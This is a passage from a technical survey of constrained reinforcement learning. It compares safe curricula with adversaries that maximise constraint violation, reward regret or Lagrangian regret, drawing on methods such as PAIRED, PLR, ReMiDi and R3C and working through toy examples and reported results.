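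A third form involves several constraints. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) describes a set of policies that nearly satisfies the constraints on average, although individual policies violate different ones. It addresses this in the same way, by clipping each violation at zero.

Methods that tune a multiplier are especially prone to cancellation over time, since the multiplier responds to the unclipped difference between cost and budget. The policy and the multiplier tend to oscillate around the solution, and only their average converges. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) bounded the clipped sum for algorithms based on linear programming, but only the unclipped sum for Lagrangian algorithms. Müller and colleagues later proved the first bound on the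 clipped sum for an efficient method that updates policy and multiplier together. The bound grows roughly as T^0.93 over T episodes, so the guaranteed average violation per episode shrinks as T^−0.07, and halving it would take about 20,000 times as many episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents an algorithm that keeps the clipped sum nearly constant however long training lasts, by training against a stricter constraint at first and relaxing it as the estimates improve. The last two results are for problems with finitely many states and actions, and both assume that some policy can satisfy the constraints with a margin.

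Pandit and colleagues study a supervisor that observes the conditions before each episode and selects one of several ready-made controllers. In each round, their algorithm uses the smallest weight on cost, up to a cap, at which the estimated cost fits the budget, rather than building the weight up from past violations. Their bound on the clipped violation holds even if an adversary picks the conditions, but it assumes that every set of conditions allows some choice that stays below the budget by a fixed margin, an assumption that an infeasible scenario breaks.

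The experiments drew conditions at random, without an adversary, from 600 start states of a simulated quadrotor and 180 days of weather for a simulated building. The new method's clipped violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of two methods that use accumulated unclipped differences. On the quadrotor, those two methods needed about 10,000 episodes to settle, while the new one needed fewer than 1,000. More than half of the two methods' violation occurred before they settled.

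The supervisor's ability to see the conditions matters. *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result about adversaries that may change the rewards and constraints from one episode to the next. Against such an adversary, no algorithm can guarantee that its violation and its reward shortfall relative to the best fixed policy that meets the constraints on average will both become negligible per episode. The paper's own bounds get worse in proportion to how much the adversary interferes.

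### Safe curriculum generation

Clipped violation is best known as a measure of harm during training. At each episode, Koprulu and colleagues take the policy's expected cost, averaged over the current distribution of training scenarios, subtract the budget, and clip the result at zero. They call the sum over episodes "constraint violation regret". Because they clip after averaging, the mixture with 85 per cent clear roads would add nothing to the sum.

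Their method, safe curriculum generation, tries to keep this sum low by choosing scenarios in which the policy is already fairly safe. It builds on CURROT, a curriculum method that gradually moves the training scenarios towards those of deployment and keeps only scenarios in which the policy earns enough reward. In each round, safe curriculum generation samples scenarios, runs and updates the policy, and stores the successful scenarios in a buffer. The definition of success changes over three phases:

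1. At first, a scenario is successful if its cost is no higher than the median cost in the buffer. The method samples new scenarios near the successful ones, favouring those with low cost, until the median falls to a set threshold.
2. Success then depends on reward, which must be at least the buffer's median. This phase ends when the median reaches a reward threshold.
3. Finally, the method moves towards the deployment scenarios, keeping those in which the policy does well enough on both reward and cost.

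The safety-maze task shows why the order matters. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach a goal in a corridor along the top, with a hazardous area in between. Each scenario sets the goal's position and how close the agent must get to it. CURROT ignores cost, so it places goals in the hazardous area as it moves them toward the top. An agent trained on them either learns to drive through the hazard or stays out and fails. Safe curriculum generation moves the goals up a safe column on the right. When it puts a goal in a hazardous or walled area, the required distance is large enough for the agent to succeed from outside.

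The other tasks are safety-goal, safety-passage and safety-push. In the first two, a simulated car steers around hazards using lidar readings. In safety-push, the agent must also push a box to the goal and can get stuck in a dead end. Training lasted 1.5 to 3 million steps, with ten random seeds in the maze and five elsewhere. The researchers compared their method with five existing curriculum methods (CURROT, SPDL, PLR, GoalGAN and ALP-GMM) and three simpler baselines. One trained directly on the deployment scenarios, one replaced CURROT's reward threshold with a cost threshold, and one subtracted cost from reward. Every method used the same multiplier-based learning algorithm.

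Safe curriculum generation was the only method whose median run ended with both zero cost and the highest success rate in all three tasks (the maze, safety-goal and safety-push). CURROT also ended with zero cost and 100 per cent success in the maze, but with far more constraint violation during training. Among the methods that reached the best final result on a task, safe curriculum generation had the lowest constraint violation regret.

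Some methods had equally low or lower violation, but they did not learn the task reliably. In the maze, training directly on the deployment scenarios gave the lowest total violation, probably because many of those policies learned to avoid the hazard without ever reaching the goal. A low total is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate.

In safety-push, several runs ended with unsafe policies when the first phase of the method was removed. Removing the first two phases led to the highest violation during training of any variant. Halving the cost threshold from 1 to 0.5 lowered the violation in some runs, but the results varied more and several final policies incurred some cost.

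These experiments cannot distinguish violation from expected cost as a score, because the budget was zero in every task and costs are never negative, so clipping had no effect and the two numbers were identical. None of the baselines deliberately sought out high-violation scenarios, so the experiments also leave open how well such an adversary would have performed.

### Low violation first or high violation first

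Safe curriculum generation favours scenarios where the policy violates the budget least, while a violation-maximising adversary favours those where it violates the budget most. Which is better depends mainly on where training happens. On a real robot or vehicle, every violation may cause damage, so it makes sense to begin with scenarios where the policy is safe. Zuo and colleagues mention power grids, where repeated violations wear out equipment, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations can do irreversible harm.

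A violation in a simulator uses up only computing time, so the cost that matters is that of the final policy, and the policy learns little about the constraint from scenarios it already handles safely. Starting with safe scenarios can also delay that learning. In the maze, total violation measured on the deployment scenarios, rather than the training ones, took longest to level off under safe curriculum generation. These violations did no harm because the policy was not yet training on the deployment scenarios, but it would have been a poor choice to deploy the policy before the total levelled off.

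Even in simulation, a trainer could reasonably begin with low-violation scenarios and switch to high-violation ones once the policy is competent. An untrained policy exceeds its budget almost everywhere, so the scenarios with the largest violations may simply be too hard for now, or impossible for any policy. Liu and colleagues gradually widened their attacks on observations for a similar reason. The trainer could finish the adversarial phase in the simulator before moving to hardware, then return to the safest scenarios for the first real episodes.

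### Training where safety is uncertain

Another option is to look for scenarios where it is unclear whether the policy is safe. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) does this for the probability of violation. The method labels each episode as safe or unsafe by any chosen criterion, which could be whether total cost exceeds d, although the paper does not use a cost budget.

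During ordinary training, they also train a neural network that compresses states into a small set of numbers and can generate new states from them. They then run the trained policy for 1,000 episodes and use the results to fit two boundaries, one strict and one lenient, around the region of the compressed space where the policy appears safe. They call the states between the two boundaries tentatively unsafe. In a second round of training, episodes begin in generated tentatively unsafe states or, if the simulator does not allow that, in ordinary start states that tend to lead to tentatively unsafe ones.

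The method also gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of violation, which hold with high confidence under the paper's assumptions. The table shows these bounds for two standard simulated tasks, a four-legged walker (Ant) and a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole). Each method in the last four rows had 100,000 further episodes of training.

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
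| More ordinary training | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
| CoDE, an environment generator | 0.08–0.29 | 0.15–0.29 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Tentatively unsafe states | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |

Targeting the uncertain states gave the narrowest range and the lowest upper bound on both tasks, and its average rewards were within two percentage points of the best method's. The improvement over curriculum adversarial training was small, particularly on CartPole, and an upper bound of 0.15 or 0.18 is still far too high for most safety-critical uses.

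An adversary that maximised the probability of violation would instead choose states beyond the lenient boundary, where the policy almost always fails. Prashant and Easwaran's method excludes those states. This probably removes many states from which no policy could recover, but it also removes states where the policy always fails but could learn to succeed.

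## Adversaries that maximise reward regret

Reward regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward that any policy could earn in the scenario. When the policy fails, its regret is zero if every other policy would also fail and large if another policy could have reached the goal, so regret distinguishes impossible scenarios from ones that the policy could learn to handle.

The idea comes from decision theory. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, a rule called minimax regret. Dennis and colleagues relate it to two older rules. Training on random scenarios follows Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely, and training against a reward-minimising adversary follows Abraham Wald's rule of preparing for the worst outcome.

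### How PAIRED works

Computing exact regret requires the best policy for each scenario, and finding it is intractable in most environments, as *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) notes. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) uses a second policy in place of the best one. It trains three learners. The protagonist is the policy that the trainer wants, the antagonist is the second policy and attempts the same scenarios, and the adversary builds the scenarios. One round in the maze experiments goes as follows.

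1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and then up to 50 blocks, one at a time, on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

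Suppose the protagonist earns 0, 0.6 and 0 in three attempts and the antagonist's best attempt earns 0.8. The protagonist's average is 0.2, so the regret estimate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the adversary walls off the goal, every attempt by either policy earns 0, so the estimate is 0. The adversary is therefore rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve. Faster solutions earn more reward, so its best choice is the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

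The adversary also learns nothing from a score of zero. Dennis and colleagues tried having the adversary build mazes by going through the grid square by square. In the mazes that policies then solved, the path to the goal averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the usual method. They suspect that the untrained adversary produced mostly impossible mazes, which left all three learners without a signal. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise criticises the antagonist as a poor guide to regret when it has nothing to learn from.

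### When minimising regret guarantees success

Theorem 1 of the PAIRED paper gives conditions under which minimax regret produces a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Every achievable reward must count either as a success, between S_min and S_max, or as a failure, between F_min and F_max. The theorem then assumes that:

- F_min ≤ F_max < S_min ≤ S_max
- S_max − S_min < S_min − F_max
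- F_max − F_min < S_min − F_max
- at least one policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible

The middle two, the gap conditions, require the gap between the worst success and the best failure to be wider than both the spread of rewards among successes and the spread among failures.

To prove this, let G = S_min − F_max. A policy that succeeds in every solvable scenario has regret of at most S_max − S_min in those scenarios and at most F_max − F_min in unsolvable ones. Both bounds are below G. A policy that minimises worst-case regret must do at least as well, so its regret is also below G in every scenario. Failing in a solvable scenario would give it a regret of at least G, so it must succeed in all of them.

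The other two rules, maximising the lowest reward and maximising the average reward, lack this property. Suppose rewards from 75 to 100 count as successes and rewards from −1 to 0 count as failures. Policy A earns 0 in both of two scenarios, while policy B earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximising the lowest reward favours A, which never succeeds, because its lowest reward is 0 and B's is −1. Maximising the average can also favour a policy that succeeds less often. A policy that earns 75 in each of five scenarios always succeeds, but a policy that earns 100 in four of them and 0 in the fifth has a higher average, 80.

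The gap conditions are hard to meet. In the maze task, reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and almost 1, depending on speed, and failing earns 0. Rewards for success therefore vary by about 0.9, while the gap between failure and the slowest success is only 0.1, so the theorem does not strictly cover the paper's maze experiments. In such a task, a minimax-regret policy could fail a maze it could have solved slowly in order to avoid being much too slow in another.

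Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist minimises worst-case regret if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the antagonist and the adversary jointly do the best they can against the protagonist. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that neural networks are not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium. They instead learn a probability for each scenario in a finite collection and add a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which allows them to prove convergence to a locally optimal policy.

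### The maze results and what came later

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues tested policies on hand-designed mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs, and PAIRED clearly outperformed the other methods. On one labyrinth, PAIRED policies reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for policies trained against a reward-minimising adversary and none for those trained on random mazes. On another maze the figures were 18, 0 and 0 per cent. The danger of minimising reward was even plainer in a test with a one-legged hopping robot, where the adversary could apply forces to the robot's joints. Once allowed enough strength, the reward-minimising adversary held the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training.

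Later results for PAIRED were worse. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found that its adversary often settled on a narrow range of sparse mazes. In a car-racing task, the adversary built simple tracks on which the antagonist did well and the protagonist did badly. The protagonist's high regret was removable in principle, but training on those tracks did not remove it, and after five million steps the protagonist still could not drive a simple round track.

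The researchers' fixes included a bonus for varied behaviour and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. On 12 test mazes, the best combination raised the average success rate from 24 to 59 per cent. A version of prioritised level replay (PLR), which has no antagonist, did slightly better at 64 per cent. PLR generates scenarios at random, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly.

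*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on eight ordinary test mazes and eight where the policy must fetch a key to open a door. The table shows success rates averaged over eight training runs.

| How the training mazes were chosen | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with a key |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 76% | 52% |
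| PLR with an older regret estimate | 75% | 3% |
| PLR with the new regret estimate | 92% | 84% |
| Learned generator that builds the whole maze in advance | 34% | 8% |
| Learned generator that builds the maze as the policy explores | 96% | 93% |

Random mazes did far better here than in 2020, although the training set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. A learned generator that lays out the whole maze in advance, as PAIRED's does, did much worse than random choice. PLR with the older estimate also did much worse than random choice when a key was involved. A poor estimate of regret can evidently be worse than having no adversary.

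Even a perfect estimate of regret might not identify the most useful scenarios. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACE* that regret measures how much a policy could improve in theory, so it tends to favour scenarios beyond the policy's present ability. They score a maze by how far a trial update on it moves the policy's parameters. Averaged over the middle half of the results, their success rate was 96.4 per cent, against 80.8 per cent for PLR. They did not test PAIRED. Monette and colleagues, however, could calculate exact regret in their mazes, and training on it gave by far the best results on the hardest solvable ones. In a more complex family of tasks, where they could only estimate regret, they got better results with a score that favours scenarios of intermediate difficulty.

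### A comparator that ignores cost

None of these experiments includes a cost budget, so the effect of adding one has to be worked out from the definitions. That effect depends on the comparator, the policy against which regret is measured. PAIRED's antagonist is trained only to earn more reward than the protagonist, so the natural comparator is the policy with the highest reward, even if it breaks the budget.

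At the tempting shortcut, that comparator takes the fast route and earns 12. The trained policy earns 6, so its regret is 12 − 6 = 6. Yet the policy already does the best that the budget allows. For any feasible scenario, the regret is the sum of two parts:

- the best reward of any policy minus the best reward within the budget
- the best reward within the budget minus the policy's own reward

The first part is the reward lost by keeping to the budget. It is above zero wherever a tempting policy exists, and training cannot change it. The two parts are 6 and 0 at the shortcut, and 0 and 1 on the clear road. Because the adversary ranks scenarios by the total, it keeps choosing the shortcut, where the policy cannot earn more within the budget, and never chooses the clear road, where the policy could safely earn one more unit.

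The policy can bring its regret at the shortcut to zero only by taking the forbidden route. If the multiplier λ falls below 1.5, taking that route maximises the Lagrangian, because 12 − 4λ is then greater than 6. The policy's cost there rises to 5, its regret drops to zero, and the adversary stops choosing the shortcut just when the policy needs training there. Theorem 1 doesn't prevent this, because the forbidden route is a success under plain reward.

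An infeasible scenario can also have high regret. The blocked exit has zero regret only because it offers a single option. Suppose it also offered a second option with a reward of 9 and a cost of 12. Both options would break the budget, but the regret of the present policy would be 9 − 2 = 7, and the adversary would prefer the blocked exit to every other scenario. PAIRED avoids unsolvable mazes because all policies earn about the same reward in them, but policies can earn very different rewards in an infeasible scenario.

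### Regret that training cannot remove

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes the same problem in a setting without costs. Its example has two T-shaped mazes, one with the goal at the left end and the other at the right. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. The policy cannot tell the mazes apart, so the best it can do for both is to guess, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 in each. Ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9. An ideal regret-maximising adversary therefore eventually chooses only the two T-mazes, and the policy may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

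They call this regret stagnation. The policy minimises worst-case regret, but so do many others, including some that are much better at ordinary mazes, and the rule does not distinguish between them. The effect on the adversary is the same as at the shortcut, but the cause is different. At the shortcut, the policy could match the comparator but is not allowed to.

Their remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, solves a series of games instead of one.

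1. The policy and the adversary train until they reach an equilibrium.
2. The trainer fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that it can encounter in the scenarios the adversary still picks, and removes those scenarios from the adversary's options.
3. The rest of the policy trains against the adversary on the remaining scenarios, and the process repeats until the adversary has used every scenario.

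Beukman and colleagues prove that the policy keeps the lowest possible worst-case regret throughout, and that no stage raises the highest regret among the scenarios not yet used. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a few fixed-length stages. In each new stage, it rejects scenarios that are indistinguishable to the policy from earlier ones.

"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" compared ReMiDi with PLR, giving both the exact regret. When the adversary could choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on a held-out set of ordinary mazes. ReMiDi moved on to training on ordinary mazes and did better on the held-out set.

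The difference is clearer in a game with 64 levers, where one lever earns 1 and the others earn −1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, and all rewards are then ten times as large. Guessing earns about −9.7 on average, while a policy that knew the answer would earn 10, so the regret is about 19.7 and cannot be reduced. When the answer is visible, regret cannot exceed 2. PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its policy failed even when the answer was visible, whereas ReMiDi's policy was always right in that case. Both guessed equally well when the answer was hidden. ReMiDi also earned far more reward than PLR in four simulated walking tasks with a similar trap, for example 257 against −50 with a four-legged robot.

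Beukman and colleagues built these tests to have irreducible regret, and they say that stagnation had rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well in every scenario, and another is that existing methods measure regret imprecisely. Stagnation is likely to be more common with a cost budget. A budget is hardly needed unless it reduces the attainable reward in some scenarios, so most useful budgets create some irreducible regret.

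The refinement would only partly help in the four-scenario example. The first stage would end at the shortcut, and the second would move to the clear road, where the policy would learn to earn 10. The remaining scenarios, the narrow gap and the blocked exit, both have zero regret, so the adversary's objective would not favour the gap, where the policy could reduce its cost, over the exit, where it could not.

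### A comparator that keeps to the budget

A simpler remedy is to measure regret against the best policy that meets the budget in that scenario. The score then excludes the reward that any policy must give up to stay within the budget. Constrained learning theory similarly keeps reward and safety separate. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, 2020), for example, analyses reward regret and constraint satisfaction as separate measures.

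| Scenario | Policy's reward | Best reward of any policy | Best reward within the budget | Regret against any policy | Regret within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Tempting shortcut | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Narrow gap | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Blocked exit | 2 | 2 | none | 0 | none |

The adversary now picks the clear road, the only scenario in which the policy could get more reward without exceeding the budget. Once the policy has learned the faster option there, its regret is zero in every scenario.

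In the narrow gap, the policy earns 7 by exceeding the cost budget, while the comparator earns 5 within it. The regret is −2, so the adversary ranks the most useful scenario for safety training below all the other feasible ones. A negative regret means that the policy is tempting, so it must be over the budget. But a policy can violate the budget without having negative regret. One that earned 4 in the gap at a cost of 6 would have a regret of 1, and one that earned 5 at a cost of 4 would have a regret of 0. Ranking scenarios by absolute regret would therefore catch the violation with a regret of −2 but miss the one with a regret of 0.

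Regret is undefined in the blocked-exit scenario because no comparator keeps to the budget there. A trainer can exclude such scenarios only after identifying them. An antagonist's reward does not identify them, because the antagonist always earns some reward, whether or not it keeps to the budget.

In PAIRED, the antagonist's training determines the comparator. An antagonist trained on reward alone approximates the best policy regardless of budget, while one trained with a multiplier approximates the best policy within the budget. The second approximation may be loose, because multiplier methods often finish above their budget, as Tetteh and Fleming found. An antagonist that exceeds the budget earns more reward than the budget allows, which brings back some of the false regret at the shortcut. PAIRED makes this worse by using the antagonist's best attempt, since the attempt with the highest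 reward may be one that exceeded the budget.

### Lost reward and avoidable cost

With either comparator, the policy affects its regret only through its own reward, so two policies that earn the same reward in a scenario have the same regret there, whatever their costs. Suppose that the narrow gap had another option with a reward of 7 and a cost of 1. The present policy, with a reward of 7 and a cost of 4, could then cut its cost by 3 without losing reward. Its regret would still be zero against both comparators, and the adversary would still not select the gap.

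Reward regret is better suited to finding excessive caution. On some of the tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, policies trained against cost-maximising attacks lost up to half of their reward. Expected cost and violation would not measure how much of that loss was unnecessary, but regret against a comparator that stays within the budget would. For a policy within its budget, this regret is positive exactly when the policy could earn more reward without exceeding the budget.

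## Adversaries that maximise Lagrangian regret

Lagrangian regret adds the avoidable cost that reward regret leaves out. With π′ as the comparator, the policy with the highest Lagrangian value in scenario θ, the score is

[R(π′, θ) − λ (C(π′, θ) − d)] − [R(π, θ) − λ (C(π, θ) − d)]

Both brackets contain the term λd, so it cancels:

[R(π′, θ) − R(π, θ)] + λ [C(π, θ) − C(π′, θ)]

The score is therefore the policy's lost reward plus λ times its extra cost, both relative to the comparator. Either part can be negative, but their sum is at least zero because π is itself a candidate comparator.

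In the narrow gap at λ = 2, the lost reward is 5 − 7 = −2 and the extra cost is 4 − 1 = 3, so the Lagrangian regret is −2 + 2 × 3 = 4. Adding the option imagined earlier, which earns 7 at a cost of 1, would raise the lost reward to 0 and the Lagrangian regret to 6, but reward regret would stay at zero.

Because d cancels, the budget affects the adversary's choice only through λ. This does no harm when all scenarios share one budget. When budgets differ, for example 10 units in a crowded car park and 1 on an empty road, a single λ gives a unit of cost the same weight in both places, even if the policy is within its budget in the car park and over it on the road.

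### How λ changes the adversary's choice

The table shows the regret of the same policy in the same four scenarios at different multipliers, with the adversary's pick in bold.

| Scenario | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tempting shortcut | **6** | **2** | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow gap | 0 | 1 | **4** | **28** |
| Blocked exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0 cost carries no penalty, so the score equals the reward regret of the previous section. At λ = 1 the adversary still picks the shortcut. The comparator takes the fast route there at any λ below 1.5 and exceeds the budget by 4 units, so training at λ = 1 teaches the policy to do the same. The adversary switches to the gap once λ exceeds 8/7 (about 1.14). It never picks the clear road, although the policy could safely earn one more unit of reward there.

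As λ grows, cost dominates the score, and regret divided by λ approaches the avoidable cost, which is the policy's cost minus the lowest achievable cost. In the earlier pair of feasible scenarios with costs of 30 and 28, an adversary that maximises Lagrangian regret at a large λ therefore starts with the scenario that costs 28, because training can remove far more cost there.

If λ is large, however, the comparator gives up reward to avoid cost that the budget permits. Consider a fifth scenario with two options, (10, 1) and (9, 0). With a budget of 1, the policy should choose the first. Without the budget term, the first option is worth 8 at λ = 2 and the second is worth 9, so a policy that chooses correctly has a regret of 1. The comparator chooses correctly here only if λ is at most 1, and at the tempting shortcut only if λ is at least 1.5, so no single multiplier works for both. A separate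 multiplier for each scenario would resolve the conflict, but the trainer would have to learn one for every layout that the adversary can produce.

### Zero regret does not mean compliance

A policy can have zero Lagrangian regret and still exceed its budget. At λ = 1, a policy that takes the fast route at the shortcut matches the comparator exactly but incurs five times the permitted cost. At the blocked exit, the policy has zero regret at every λ but incurs a cost of 8.

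Even in a single scenario, there may be no multiplier λ at which only the best policy within the budget has zero regret. Suppose the budget is 25 and there are two routes, a slow one with reward 10 and cost 0 and a fast one with reward 20 and cost 50. The best policy within the budget takes each route half the time, for an average reward of 15 and an average cost of 25. At λ = 0.2, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 10, so a policy that always takes the fast route also has zero regret, although its cost is twice the budget. At any other λ, the best policy within the budget has positive regret, because the comparator always takes the fast route when λ is below 0.2 and the slow one when it is above.

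Regret does limit how far over the budget a policy can be. Suppose that expected rewards lie between 0 and some maximum M. The comparator is worth at least as much as a policy with the lowest achievable cost, and it follows that

C(π, θ) − lowest achievable cost ≤ (regret + M) / λ

With rewards of up to 12 and λ = 2, a policy with zero regret can exceed the minimum cost by up to 6 units. At λ = 120, the limit is 0.1. In a feasible scenario, the minimum cost is within the budget, so the policy exceeds the budget by no more than this limit. A trainer can therefore get close to compliance by fixing a very large λ, but this causes the excessive caution described above.

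### Applying PAIRED's guarantee to a budget

Theorem 1 of Dennis and colleagues gives another way to link regret to compliance. It guarantees success wherever success is possible, provided that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wide enough. The theorem was not written for budgets, and no experiment has tested the derivation that extends it to them.

Let success mean that the policy's expected cost in a scenario is within the budget. A policy that succeeds scores its expected reward, and a policy that fails scores its expected reward minus a fixed penalty P. If any reward from 0 to M can occur in either case, then:

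- successes score between 0 and M
- failures score between −P and M − P
- the gap between the worst success and the best failure is P − M

Each class has a spread of M, and the theorem requires the gap, P − M, to be wider than either spread. P must therefore exceed 2M.

Rewards in the four-scenario example go up to 12, so a penalty of 25 is enough. The policy's regrets on this new score are 1 on the clear road, 0 at the shortcut, 5 − (7 − 25) = 23 in the gap, and 0 at the blocked exit, so the adversary picks the gap. More generally, a policy that breaks the budget in a feasible scenario has a regret above M there, while a policy that complies in every feasible scenario has a regret of at most M in all scenarios. Minimising the worst-case regret therefore produces a compliant policy, as long as a single policy can meet the budget in all the feasible scenarios.

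The fixed penalty is awkward to train with. Reducing the cost in the gap from 4 to 2 does not reduce the penalty, because 2 is still over the budget of 1. The penalty must also apply to the expected cost, which a trainer can only estimate from many episodes. Applying it to each episode instead loses the guarantee. A policy that earns 12 and breaks the budget in one episode out of 50 would lose only 25/50 = 0.5 on average, and would still score higher than most policies that never break the budget.

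Most methods instead use a penalty proportional to the excess cost. Let k be the penalty per unit, and let the excess of any failing policy lie between e_min and e_max. The best failure now scores M − k·e_min and the worst scores −k·e_max. The failures have a spread of M + k(e_max − e_min), and the gap is k·e_min − M. For the gap to be wider,

k (2·e_min − e_max) > 2M

No value of k achieves this unless the largest violation is less than twice the smallest. With violations between 4 and 6 units and rewards up to 12, k must exceed 12. With violations between 1 and 10, no value of k is large enough. The condition will almost never hold for expected costs, since a policy can usually exceed its budget by a tiny amount.

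The proof uses the spread among failures only for scenarios in which success is impossible. If every scenario is feasible, a proportional penalty guarantees approximate compliance. A policy that complies everywhere has a regret of at most M, so the minimax-regret policy does too. Exceeding the budget by e units gives a regret of at least k·e − M. The minimax-regret policy can therefore exceed the budget by at most 2M/k units in any scenario, which is 0.24 units for M = 12 and k = 100. This assumes that the penalty is clipped, so that a policy gains nothing by going further below its budget. The ordinary Lagrangian rewards going further below budget, so its guarantee is weaker.

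### Minimising the Lagrangian itself

Existing experiments have used a simpler adversary that minimises the policy's Lagrangian value without comparing it with the best attainable value. The table shows the difference at λ = 2, leaving out the constant budget term.

| Scenario | Policy's value, R − 2C | Best attainable value | Lagrangian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Tempting shortcut | 4 | 4 | 0 |
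| Narrow gap | −1 | 3 | **4** |
| Blocked exit | **−14** | −14 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the Lagrangian picks the blocked exit, as does one that maximises expected cost, because unavoidable cost lowers the policy's value as much as avoidable cost does. Regret is the best attainable value minus the policy's value, so the unavoidable cost cancels out.

Research on worst-case Lagrangians mostly limits this problem in another way. Its adversaries can alter only transition probabilities or physical parameters, such as the length of a robot's leg, and not the layout. These changes must stay within a set range around a nominal model, and if that range is narrow, the lowest achievable cost can't rise much.

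### Separate worst cases for reward and cost

An early example is the R3C objective (robust return, robust constraint) of Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. It uses two worst cases, the model with the lowest reward and the model with the highest cost, and combines them into a single value:

lowest expected reward − λ × highest expected cost

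The budget is absent here too. Mankowitz and colleagues drop it because it is a constant that doesn't affect how the policy improves, and they use it only to update λ.

R3C can be more pessimistic than any single scenario because its two worst cases can come from different models. Among the three feasible scenarios, it would pair the shortcut's reward of 6 with the gap's cost of 4. At λ = 2 this gives 6 − 8 = −2, which is lower than the value in any of the three. The pair also matches no scenario that an adversary could train the policy on.

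In the experiments, a simulated robot acted in the unaltered simulator. At each step, the researchers also computed where the same action would have led in three altered versions of it, and the learning algorithm used the worst of the resulting estimates. They then tested the policies on nine or ten other alterations. The table gives averages over six tasks for two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The maximum reward is 1,000.

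| Worst case used for | D4PG: reward | D4PG: excess cost | DMPO: reward | DMPO: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Training for the worst-case reward barely improved safety, while training for the worst-case cost reduced the excess over the budget by more than a third. Using both gave the best averages, although the differences in reward are often no larger than the reported spread of 57 to 93 points. Even R3C exceeded the budget by 0.10. The tasks that the paper describes have budgets of 0.1 and 0.115, so its average cost was still about twice the budget. On one walking task, however, the policies trained for the worst-case cost stayed so far below the budget that Mankowitz and colleagues call them overly conservative.

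Combining separate worst cases also causes the failure of strong duality that Ma and colleagues found. In their two-state example, the constraint is a minimum on a second reward rather than a maximum on cost. With that minimum at 0.2, their formulas give a value of 1.500 for the best policy that meets the constraint and 1.509 for the game with a multiplier. That best policy takes one of the two actions about 89 per cent of the time. Whatever the multiplier, always taking that action or never taking it gives a higher Lagrangian value, and one of these policies exceeds the minimum while the other falls short of it.

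### Comparing reward, cost and the Lagrangian

*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) comes closest to directly testing different adversary objectives. It starts from the robust constrained policy gradient algorithm of Russel, Benosman and Van Baar. For each state and action, that algorithm finds the worst permitted probabilities for the next state, defining "worst" by either reward or cost. Bossens adds a version that defines it by the Lagrangian and so uses the same worst-case model for both reward and cost.

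The permitted range limits the total change in the probabilities. If the limit is 0.3, the adversary can move up to 0.15 of the probability from good next states to the worst one. Bossens points out that this can make training unstable. The policy faces the worst case from the start, and if the critic wrongly rates one state as terrible, the algorithm redirects transitions from all over the environment to that state.

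A second new method, Adversarial RCPG, therefore learns the worst case gradually. The adversary is a neural network that outputs next-state probabilities. It starts from the nominal model and takes small gradient steps that lower the policy's Lagrangian value, while a separate multiplier penalises it for leaving the permitted range.

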